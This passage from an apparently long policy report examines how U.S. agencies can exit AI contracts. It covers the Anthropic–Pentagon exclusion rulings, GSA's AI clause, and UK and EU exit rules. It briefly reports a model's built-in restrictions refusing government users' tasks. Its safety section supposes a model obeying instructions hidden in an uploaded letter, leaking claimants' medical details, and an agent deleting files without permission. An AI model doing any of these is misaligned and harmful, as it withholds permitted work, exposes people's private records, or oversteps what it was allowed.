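| National Nuclear Security Administration | Paused work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic | Week of 2 March |
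| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | 3 March |
| Department of Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all staff | Early March |

The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, then on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A continuity planner would have identified dependencies and alternatives first. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, paused its work with Claude at once, even though the military had 180 days to remove Claude from its own most sensitive systems.

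The President's post limited the phase-out period to "Agencies like the Department of War" that used Claude "at various levels". A civilian agency that depended on the model could have argued that it qualified. Most civilian agencies seem to have read the order strictly, perhaps because an agency that hesitated would have had to explain itself to the White House.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the District Court suspended the President's directive, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. GSA then restored its Anthropic services, and other agencies could return to Claude but did not have to. If the benefits office had lost its model on 27 February and got it back the day Lin ruled, it would have gone 27 days without the model and built up a backlog of about 18,000 claims, but it would not yet have missed its 60-day limit.

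Many of these agencies had stopped using Claude without ending a contract, which probably made it easier to resume using it. Accounts differ on whether contracts were terminated. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. But government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and Lin attributed the lack of terminations to her own order.

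The government's interest in Anthropic soon revived. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use it, and that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was still excluding Anthropic as a security risk. The administration remained divided in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

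### The California ruling

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because challenges under the two exclusion statutes go to different courts. In California, it challenged the section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban. The District Court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her decision still allowed it to terminate its contracts lawfully. It could have removed Claude through normal procurement, with Anthropic's help.

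The government needed stronger grounds to exclude Anthropic. Lin read section 3252, which refers to an "adversary", as aimed at covert acts. On that reading, a company does not become an adversary by stubbornly and openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic could not reach its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim it based largely on the company's public criticism.

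The department had also skipped steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's regulation called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had acted without first giving it a hearing.

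Thayer thought Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for a supplier it can depend on. That need is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin's ruling allowed, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic as a saboteur.

### The appeals ruling

The section 4713 case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The Pentagon's exclusion stayed in force while the wider government ban remained blocked, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) noted.

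On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

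Lin had examined what appear to be the same events and considered them of little significance. In 2025, some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts were refused because it was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

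The difference in wording between the statutes explains part of the disagreement. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about the facts and the Constitution:

| Issue | California, section 3252 | Washington, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
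| Hearing | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Power to exclude Anthropic | No | Yes |

At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. All large language models, including those that replaced Claude, are unpredictable in this sense, and developers train them to refuse some requests. If unpredictability and built-in refusals are enough to justify exclusion, section 4713 lets an agency head exclude almost any AI supplier. The majority's stronger ground is the dispute over a live operation, which was specific to Anthropic.

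The ruling could make section 4713 attractive to an agency that wants to remove an AI supplier from its contractors' products as well as its own contracts. But the department's experience suggests that engineers will need just as long to replace the model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels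 that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to resume using Claude.

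## Writing exit terms into an AI contract

The benefits office has no agreed way to pause its model, no right to a long handover and no fixed price for one, mostly because nobody put those terms in its contract. An agency can get them most cheaply before it signs, while several suppliers are still competing for the contract. Since 2025, the White House has told agencies to write some exit terms into AI contracts, and GSA's standard AI clause, in force since 19 October 2026, provides wording for several of them.

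### What the White House requires

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies to guard against vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too slow or expensive to be practical. Their contracts are to include terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear pricing. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

M-25-22 leaves the details to each agency, including how many days a handover should last and what it should cost. Model portability is the hardest term to get, since developers rarely hand over their weights. The memorandum binds only agencies, so it has no effect on a supplier until a contracting officer puts the terms in a contract. GSA based its AI clause on M-25-22, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

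Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. New contracts must include these principles and make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. The order does not specify how long that period is or which costs count.

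OMB followed the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, which imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The order itself sets the rule on who pays for decommissioning.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA published its first draft of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026, a week after it took Anthropic off its schedule. It had planned to include the clause in the next update to schedule contracts. After companies objected, it extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of that update. It published a second draft on 17 June. GSA announced the final version on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.

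The final version of the clause is a class deviation, so GSA can withdraw it without formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. Adding it to a commercial contract normally requires the supplier's agreement. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts through an update on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

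The clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent, or a document tool in which a language model is a material feature. It does not apply to models that a contractor uses only internally. The table compares the terms that matter most for an exit.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose, irrevocable during the contract | Only the purposes and scope in the contract | No change that Will reports |
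| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Same as March | At any time |
| Notice of harmful changes | 7 days after the supplier identifies one | Same as March | 7 days, for material changes |
| Access to a successor model before the old one goes | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Reasonable efforts | Same as March, with a weaker duty if another company controls the retirement |
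| Cure before the supplier owes decommissioning costs | None specified | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem, with no set length | The usual cure notice before termination for cause |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage that the officer fills in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Conflict with vendor terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |

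The March licence, which barred refusals based on a vendor's own policies, drew some of the strongest objections. It closely resembled the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth demanded in January, although GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) did not require vendors to retrain their models. A developer with limits like Anthropic's would have had to drop them or stop selling through GSA.

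The June draft limited the licence to what the contract describes, which the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed. The change lets a supplier negotiate usage limits before signing, but under GSA's commercial terms the supplier can't cut off an agency that breaks those limits.

### Terms that make stopping easier

#### Suspending and testing the model

The final clause lets the government suspend use of the model "at any time", without citing a performance problem. An agency could always tell its staff to stop using a model, so the right mainly helps an agency that has promised a minimum level of use, because the supplier can't treat the pause as a breach.

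The harder issue is whether payment stops during a suspension. The March draft did not specify this, and Will's account of the final wording does not mention payment either. A reseller on a fixed monthly price would argue that the government chose to pause and still owes the money. If that argument succeeded, a suspension would save the benefits office no more than leaving the model unused. A sentence in the order stating whether the fee is due during a suspension could settle this.

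The government can also run its own automated tests on the model as its staff use it. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the supplier must use its best efforts to provide the tools. In the March draft, the government owned the tests and their data and did not have to show them to anyone. The benefits office could therefore run its 500 old claims through the live model every month and keep the correct answers to itself. If accuracy dropped, the contracting officer would have dated evidence for a cure notice.

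#### Owning and exporting the data

Without GSA's clause, the office might have to argue with its reseller about who owns the logs and prompts. The March and June drafts settled much of this by giving the government ownership of its staff's inputs and the model's outputs, including logs. They also gave it ownership of any "custom developments" the supplier makes specifically for the government, which the March draft defined to include models the supplier fine-tunes for the government. The supplier kept the underlying model.

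It is less clear whether connectors count as custom developments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, asked GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to exclude connectors, prompt libraries and workflow templates that suppliers reuse for other customers. Wiley explains that GSA widened the supplier's protected "background data" in the final clause to include material the supplier developed independently of the contract. A connector is probably a custom development if the reseller built it only for the claims database, but probably not if the reseller sells it to everybody.

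The June draft also required suppliers to support data export in open or standard machine-readable formats, with enough information about the data's structure for another service to use it. Suppliers could not add charges that materially impaired the government's ability to move. The Coalition objected that a company should not have to build special export tools for free. That is fair for unusual requests, but a supplier that can set its export price after receiving a termination notice has strong leverage over the agency. Asking every bidder to price the export in advance would address both concerns.

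#### Overriding the vendor's terms

The March and June drafts placed the clause in the schedule of supplies and services, which outranks the developer's licence, so a supplier could not use its own terms of service to block an export or shorten the period for testing a successor. Under the final clause, GSA's terms also override click-through agreements that an employee accepts when opening the product.

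This does not solve the benefits office's problem with prepaid licences, because a non-refundable fee clause in the licence could still take precedence over the standard settlement formula. An office that prepays should state its right to a refund in the schedule itself.

### Terms that make stopping slower or dearer

#### When the developer retires a model

The clause protects agencies least when the contractor does not control the model. If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. The contractor must then use its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

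Zava gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. Suppose the benefits office's reseller relied on that version and took its full five business days to pass on the notice, so that the office heard on 7 October, with 54 days left. Testing the successor takes 80 days, so the office would be 26 days short even if it started immediately.

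The evaluation period can also delay a justified shutdown. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault may want to withdraw the model the same day, but the contractor is supposed to use reasonable efforts to offer the successor for 30 days first. The contractor could argue that reasonable efforts don't include keeping a dangerous model online, but a contracting officer who disagreed could treat the early withdrawal as a breach. The contract should therefore exempt serious safety faults from the 30-day period.

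The seven-day deadline for reporting harmful changes starts when the supplier identifies a change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the output less accurate. By then, caseworkers may have been using the altered model for weeks. The June draft also required 30 days' warning before planned material changes, including a change of model or developer. The Coalition replied that a reseller often learns about changes only when the developer publishes its release notes. It wanted the duty to cover only what the reseller knows or could reasonably discover.

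#### Charging the supplier for removal

When an agency terminates a contract for convenience, it pays the cost of removing the model. GSA's clause lets the agency pass some of these costs to the supplier after a termination for cause, but establishing cause takes time.

The March draft had no specific cure period and no cap on costs. The June draft required the contracting officer to send the supplier written notice with enough information for it to understand the complaint and fix the problem. Crowell & Moring considered this a meaningful improvement for contractors. The Coalition still objected that the draft set no length for the cure period, and suggested 30 or 60 days. If the benefits office suspended its model for 60 days while the reseller worked on a fix, and still owed the fixed fee, the wait would cost the office about $2 million.

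The June draft also left the cap blank for the contracting officer to fill in. The Coalition argued that bidders could not price a risk that might differ from one contract to the next. GSA responded with a single cap of 25% of the affected task or delivery order. On a schedule contract, this also limits the supplier's exposure to the one agency that is leaving. A percentage of the whole contract could have been far larger.

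For the benefits office's $12 million order, the cap is $3 million. Suppose its removal costs are:

- $300,000 to export and archive the logs
- $500,000 to adapt the connectors to another model
- $480,000 to train 400 caseworkers for 16 hours each, at $75 an hour

These come to $1.28 million, well within the cap. But the office may also need $2.9 million of overtime while caseworkers read files by hand. If overtime counts as a decommissioning cost, the total rises to $4.18 million and the office must pay $1.18 million of it. The March draft did not define "decommissioning cost", and a supplier would argue that overtime is a cost of having no replacement ready.

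The cap works badly for promotional deals. If an agency placed a one-dollar order like the OneGov deal for Claude, the cap would be 25 cents, even though the agency might have connected the model to as many systems as a customer paying millions. An officer who accepts such an offer should negotiate a minimum dollar amount for the supplier's share of removal costs.

#### Deleting data too early

At the end of the contract, the supplier must permanently delete the government's data and custom developments and document the deletion. Zava notes that the final clause names "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies and backups. Deletion protects claimants, but could destroy records the office needs for appeals or for setting up the next model.

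The supplier must delay deleting the data if the government tells it to in writing. An officer who terminates at short notice should therefore include that instruction in the termination letter and lift it once staff have checked that the exported files open correctly. The Coalition also pointed out that cloud companies keep automatic backups for fixed periods and that courts sometimes order companies to preserve data. A contract could allow backups to expire on their normal schedule if the supplier states when the last one will expire and doesn't use them in the meantime.

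#### Binding the companies further down

Many of these rights are useless if the developer never agreed to them. The June draft set out four roles in the supply chain and required terms for each, which would have reached companies that were not party to the government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The Coalition argued that large developers sell on standard terms and won't negotiate with each reseller. It suggested that GSA negotiate with the main developers itself and publish a list of those that accept its terms. An agency that needed a replacement quickly could then choose one from the list.

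GSA instead dropped the four roles and tied the duties to handling government data, as Nvidia had asked in its comments. Prime contractors must now use their best efforts to vet their AI subcontractors, and can show compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of their checks. The benefits office is better off than under the old continuity clause, which binds only the reseller. But the developer may still refuse even if the reseller has made its best efforts.

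Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft of GSA's AI rule, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. After the final version, the Alliance for Digital Innovation still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the government market. Companies have an interest in predicting this, but the concern is relevant to exits because an agency with only two willing suppliers will find it harder to leave one than an agency with six.

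GSA's spokesperson responded that the changes reduced duplicate burdens, clarified contractors' duties and made the clause more commercially workable. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

### Whether safety failures are covered

In the March and June drafts, the supplier owed decommissioning costs only if the agency terminated over the unbiased AI principles. The reseller would have had to pay to remove the benefits office's model if the office had terminated because the model put political comments in letters, but not if it had terminated because the model copied other claimants' medical details into them.

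One of the two "unbiased AI" principles was truthfulness, so the gap was narrower than the name suggests. The office could have relied on that principle against a model that invents payment amounts, because such a model gives false answers to factual requests. But neither principle covered leaks, a model that obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded letter, or an AI agent that deletes files without permission.

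The final clause may have closed this gap. Will describes the 25% cap as applying after a termination for cause and does not mention a link to bias. If the supplier is now liable after any termination for cause, that would include a termination over a leak that breaches the contract. GSA also made it harder to prove a breach when the model is inaccurate, because the supplier now has to use only "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy. A careful developer could meet that duty even if its model still invents payment amounts. The office might then have to rely on the standard warranty that the service is fit for its purpose.

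Traces of the old focus remain. Suppliers must still provide documents about unbiased AI on request, and the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left less room for political misuse than the drafts had.

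Executive Order 14319 allows broader terms than those in the first two drafts. It charges the vendor for removal after a termination for "noncompliance with the contract", which can include breaking a safety term, so agencies can list safety failures in their orders without waiting for a new policy. They would be wise to do so, because if a contract mentions only the cost of removing biased models, a supplier could argue that it was meant to exclude other removals.

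One reasonable objection to charging suppliers for safety failures is that a supplier that could owe $3 million has less reason to look for faults. Its seven-day deadline for reporting a harmful change also starts only when it finds one. To reduce this problem, the contract could halve the cap for a supplier that reports a fault promptly and remove the cap for one that conceals it. The Coalition also argued that a reseller should pay only if its own conduct or configuration caused the failure. The agency would then bear the full cost of a leak that began in the developer's model. The reseller can at least negotiate a matching promise from the developer, which the agency usually can't do.

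### A checklist for the contract

The middle column of the table lists what current rules provide, although some of these provisions apply only if the contract includes the relevant clause. The last column lists proposals that go beyond those rules, using the benefits office's figures where a number is needed.

| Item | In current rules | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government can terminate for convenience without proving fault | List events that require a decision within 24 hours, such as a leak of claimants' records or a failed accuracy test |
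| Authority to suspend | GSA's clause lets the government suspend use at any time | Stop the fee during a suspension, name an official and a deputy who can order one, and let the supplier suspend for up to 72 hours over a serious fault |
| Notice | 7 days after the supplier identifies a harmful change, and 5 business days to pass on another company's retirement notice | Same-day warning of faults that could harm claimants, and at least 80 days' notice of retirement unless the model is unsafe |
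| Minimum handover period | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days with a successor model, plus up to 90 days of help under FAR 52.237-3 | 200 days of help after expiry or termination, even if the model is off |
| Price | Existing rates for up to six months under FAR 52.217-8, and a 25% cap on the supplier's share of decommissioning costs | Existing rates by the day for any continued use, fixed prices for export and training, and a list of the removal costs the supplier must pay |
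| Export formats | M-25-22 calls for portable data | Prompts, logs and settings in an open format such as JSON within 10 days, with a trial export in the first month |
| Rehearsal | Agencies must test their continuity plans, and GSA's clause lets them test the live model | One working day a year without the model, and a yearly test of a second model on the same files |
| Proof of removal | The supplier documents that it has deleted the government's data | A list of every product and account that used the model, confirmation from each subcontractor, and access logs that show no queries for 30 days |

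The supplier's 72-hour right to suspend is compatible with GSA's commercial terms, because the contract would allow the suspension. The officer should put this right in the schedule, so that it ranks alongside GSA's AI clause. The 200-day handover may raise the price, so the agency could ask bidders to quote with and without it. Any payment for those days should cover the help the office actually uses. If the office had to keep paying for the model itself, managers would be tempted to leave it running.

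If the contract had included all of these terms when the February order arrived, the benefits office could have turned off its model and stopped paying the monthly fee that day, and still called on the reseller for files and advice until 15 September. Its caseworkers would have read claims by hand until a new supplier was authorised. The office's security staff need 120 days for that authorisation, and no contract with the old supplier can shorten it.

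## Exit rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

A standard United Kingdom contract gives agencies far more than the 200 days of help the benefits office needs. The European Union relies more on legislation, which gives cloud customers a right to leave their provider and will require suppliers to withdraw some unsafe AI systems. Neither the contract nor the legislation binds American agencies, but both cover issues that American contracts usually leave unresolved.

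### Britain's Model Services Contract

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, wrote the Model Services Contract with government lawyers as a starting point for negotiating contracts for large or complex services. The UK Government's guidance, *Model Services Contract* (2025), suggests using it for contracts above about £20 million. Departments are supposed to use a framework contract instead if a suitable one is available, so an ordinary chatbot subscription would probably come with other terms. The template suits an AI service that a supplier builds into a benefits system.

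Under the UK Government's *Schedule 21 (Exit Management)* (2025), the supplier must deliver an exit plan within three months after the contract takes effect. The plan must include a timetable, explain how data and systems will move, and give a capped estimate of the charges. It also needs separate procedures for an ordinary exit and an emergency exit. An emergency exit includes any termination on less than six months' notice and a supplier's wrongful withdrawal. The emergency procedure must be based on the assumption that the supplier may be unable to help fully.

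The supplier reviews the plan every year. If the supplier shows signs of financial distress, the authority (the public body that signed the contract) can demand an update within 14 days. After a termination notice, the supplier has 20 working days to submit a final version that is ready to use. The supplier must also keep a current list of its subcontracts and software licences, which would help an authority find a banned model inside a contractor's tool.

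The authority can require help for up to 24 months after the contract ends, and can extend this to 30 months. This applies after termination as well as expiry, unlike the 90 days under FAR 52.237-3. The supplier must keep the service at its normal standard while it helps to move data, train staff and run the old and new systems side by side. If the benefits office had this contract and terminated it on 27 February 2026, it would have until 27 March to request help, which could last until February 2028. It could specify what help it wanted, and cancel that help with 20 working days' notice if the replacement was ready early.

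Leaving quickly costs more, however. Under the UK Government's *Core Terms* (2025), an authority that terminates for convenience owes a termination payment, plus a "Compensation Payment" if it gives less than 365 days' notice. But the supplier must refund any charges paid in advance for services it has not provided, which would settle the benefits office's dispute over a prepaid licence.

The supplier can terminate only if the authority fails to pay or an event outside its control disrupts the service for more than 90 days. A developer that considers its model unsafe therefore has no clearer right to leave than in the United States.

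#### Taking over the service

The contract's step-in rights let the authority take control of all or part of a service, alone or with another company's help. The UK Government's *Schedule 1 (Definitions)* (2025) lists the triggers, which include a serious risk to health or safety, a regulator's advice that stepping in is necessary, and an emergency in which the supplier has done nothing wrong.

An authority can't easily take over a language model that runs on the developer's servers, but it can take over the work the model does. For example, the benefits office could step in and have caseworkers read files by hand. During a step-in, the authority pays the normal charges minus the cost of its own action. If the office's overtime of about $440,000 a month counted as such a cost, the office would pay the reseller about $560,000 a month instead of $1 million. The office would also have to reimburse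 some of the reseller's extra expenses if the reseller was not at fault.

The authority could therefore use step-in as a safety pause, at a reduced price and without proving a breach. But it doesn't have to, and other terms encourage it to give the supplier more time. If the authority accepts a supplier's plan to fix a default, it can't terminate over that default unless the plan fails. Calling in an outside adviser normally suspends the right to terminate over the problem for 60 working days. The authority can still terminate for convenience, at the higher price.

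### Carillion and planning for a supplier's collapse

An exit plan is much less useful if the supplier has no money to carry it out. Carillion, a construction and services company, cleaned hospitals, provided school meals and maintained prisons before it went into liquidation in January 2018. The Official Receiver, a public official who handles insolvencies, kept most of its public services running with government money while other organisations took them over, but construction of two large hospitals stopped.

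The collapse showed that a service can continue after its supplier fails if the workers and equipment are still there and somebody pays for them. It also showed that officials need to know in advance which services depend on which parts of a company. The British government responded with resolution planning, in which important suppliers give officials information about their corporate structure and public contracts for use in an insolvency.

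The Cabinet Office's *Resolution Planning* (2021) sets rules for critical service contracts in central government. The Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 24 (Corporate Resolution Planning)* adapts these rules for framework contracts. Under the schedule, the buyer decides whether a contract is critical. Within five working days of the contract's start, and every year after that, the supplier must report whether it is a "Public Sector Dependent Supplier".

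A large AI developer would probably not count as dependent on the public sector, because most of its customers are private, so the buyer would have to classify the contract as critical to get the planning information. A liquidator could keep a hosted model running for a while by paying for computers and a few engineers, much as the Official Receiver paid Carillion's cleaners. Paying to keep the model running would not help if the government had removed it because it was dangerous.

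Resolution planning also does not guarantee continuity. The Cabinet Office's *Insolvency of supplier(s) of critical services to the public sector*, an entry in the national risk register, assumes that departments have reasonable recovery measures but that these cannot fully make up for the lost service.

### Buying a replacement in Britain

An authority that loses its supplier may need to buy from another without competition, which British law calls a direct award. The Procurement Act 2023 allows this if "extreme and unavoidable urgency" makes it strictly necessary. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains that the authority must not have caused the urgency and must have been unable to foresee it. Allowing too little time for a competition does not count as such urgency. The American urgency exception depends mainly on injury to the government, and a separate rule bars poor planning as a justification.

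This test could be awkward for an authority that switches off a model on its own initiative, because a competitor could argue that the authority caused the urgency itself. The authority has a good reply if the supplier's fault forced the decision, but a weaker one if its staff had known about the fault for months.

The authority must publish a transparency notice before it makes a direct award, according to the UK Government's *Guidance*. This need not cause much delay. Osborne Clarke's *Direct awards get post-pandemic overhaul under the new UK Procurement Act* notes that the law sets no minimum gap between the notice and the award, and that urgent awards also avoid the usual standstill period before signature.

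The Act also gives buyers ways to keep an incumbent supplier. For example, they can buy additional supplies from the incumbent if a new supplier's product would be incompatible and cause disproportionate technical difficulties (DLA Piper, 2024). An AI supplier whose model is built into a department's software could argue that this applies, although connectors that work with several models would undermine that argument.

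An excluded supplier can sometimes still receive a direct award. Section 41 of the *Procurement Act 2023* allows this when the authority needs the contract to operate critical national infrastructure, when refusing the award would prejudice military operations, or when the need is extremely urgent and no other supplier can deliver in time. The Pentagon wrote its own exemptions for Claude, whereas a British department would have a statutory basis for continuing to buy. This makes the exception more transparent, but it also gives officials another way to keep a supplier that the rules would otherwise exclude.

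### The EU's right to switch cloud services

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. It applies to "data processing services", which the law firm Mills & Reeve says include most software sold over the internet.

The provider can require no more than two months' notice. A transition period of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider must give reasonable help and take care to keep the service running. Travers Smith's *The Data Act's changes to cloud services contracts* explains that the customer can extend this period once, for as long as it considers appropriate, but the provider can extend it only under specific conditions. According to the text reproduced by Hannes Snellman, the customer has at least 30 more days after the transition to retrieve its data.

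Suppose the benefits office were in an EU country and gave two months' notice on 27 February 2026. The standard transition would end on 27 May, 111 days before the replacement was ready. The office could use its one extension to move the end of the transition to 15 September, then retrieve any remaining data until at least 15 October.

#### What leaving costs

From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch itself. They can still impose early termination penalties if they disclosed them before the customer signed (DLA Piper, 2025). A provider might try to set the penalty close to the fees for the rest of the term, in which case the benefits office could leave but would save little money.

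DLA Piper also reads the switching right as covering contracts from before September 2025, but a draft reform from April 2026 would exempt many older software contracts from most of the switching rules, though not from the limits on switching charges. An office with such a contract should check whether the exemption has become law.

#### Whether it covers AI models

The Data Act does not specifically mention language models sold as a service, but its broad definition fits a model well if customers reach it over the internet and it runs on computers shared among them. A developer could object that it sells answers rather than computing, but much other online software also hides the computing from its users. The case for coverage is much weaker when the model is installed on the customer's own machines.

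Even where the Act applies, the right to export covers the customer's data and digital assets, and providers can withhold data about their service's internal workings to protect trade secrets. The office could expect to export its prompts and stored files, but not the developer's model weights.

### When the AI Act requires a stop

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A tool that only summarises files might be exempt from these rules because its work is preparatory, unless it profiles claimants.

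Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the deployers. Article 26(5), in the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer doesn't need to prove a breach, and the article has no exception for essential work.

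These duties would largely resolve the earlier example in which hidden text made a model leak medical details. If the system were high-risk, the benefits office would have to stop using it and the provider would have to fix or disable it immediately. Both duties would apply even if the contracting officer could not be reached. But the provider might not be the model's developer. An office that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to decide claims can itself become the provider, and it then has both duties.

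The duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, shortly before most were due to start:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Provider must correct or withdraw, and deployer must suspend, in areas such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| National authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
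| Existing high-risk systems for public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An existing system must comply sooner if its design changes significantly after the first or second date in the table. This could happen often with language models because developers regularly retire old versions. However, a supplier might argue that a new version of the same model is not a significant change.

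National authorities already have some power to act against systems that break the Act. If an authority finds a breach, it must order the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. If the operator does not comply, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system, as the European Commission's *Article 79* explains. Until the high-risk duties begin, authorities can probably use this power mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

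The July regulation also strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises some AI systems directly. The office can fine an operator up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the operator ignores a decision. But it must first send preliminary findings and then allow a "reasonable period" for compliance, so the procedure may be too slow to stop a model that is leaking records.

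### How the three systems compare

| Question | United States, by default | Model Services Contract | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parties plan the exit before they sign? | Only if the agency adds exit terms, as OMB tells civilian agencies to do | They agree the duties before signing, and the plan follows within three months | Cloud contracts must include switching terms, but nobody has to plan a replacement |
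| How long does the handover last? | No guaranteed period, though optional clauses can add 90 days and six months | Up to 24 months, or 30 with an extension | Up to 30 days after the notice period, or longer if the customer chooses |
| Can a safety finding trigger a stop? | Not under the standard contract, but OMB's rules make civilian agencies stop some non-compliant uses | It allows the authority to step in | It will require a stop for high-risk systems |

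The British template is the most useful of the three for an agency that has already decided to leave its supplier, because the supplier has to help even after a sudden termination. The template does not require a department to stop using a dangerous model. The AI Act will require that, but without requiring the department to have a fallback. A European benefits office might therefore have to suspend its model on the day it discovers a risk, with no second model ready and no translator to read the Somali doctor's letter.

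Military systems largely fall outside both the British and EU rules. The British guidance marks the Model Services Contract as unsuitable for defence and security purchases, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry that depended on one model as heavily as the Pentagon did would have to negotiate its own exit rules.

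## Whether the rules favour keeping AI systems running

The charge that procurement rules keep AI running can mean that the rules favour continuing the work, keeping the supplier, or keeping a particular model running. At the benefits office, the work is deciding claims, the supplier is the reseller, and the model is the one that summarises the files. An agency can keep one of these and drop another, as the State Department did when it replaced the model behind its chatbot.

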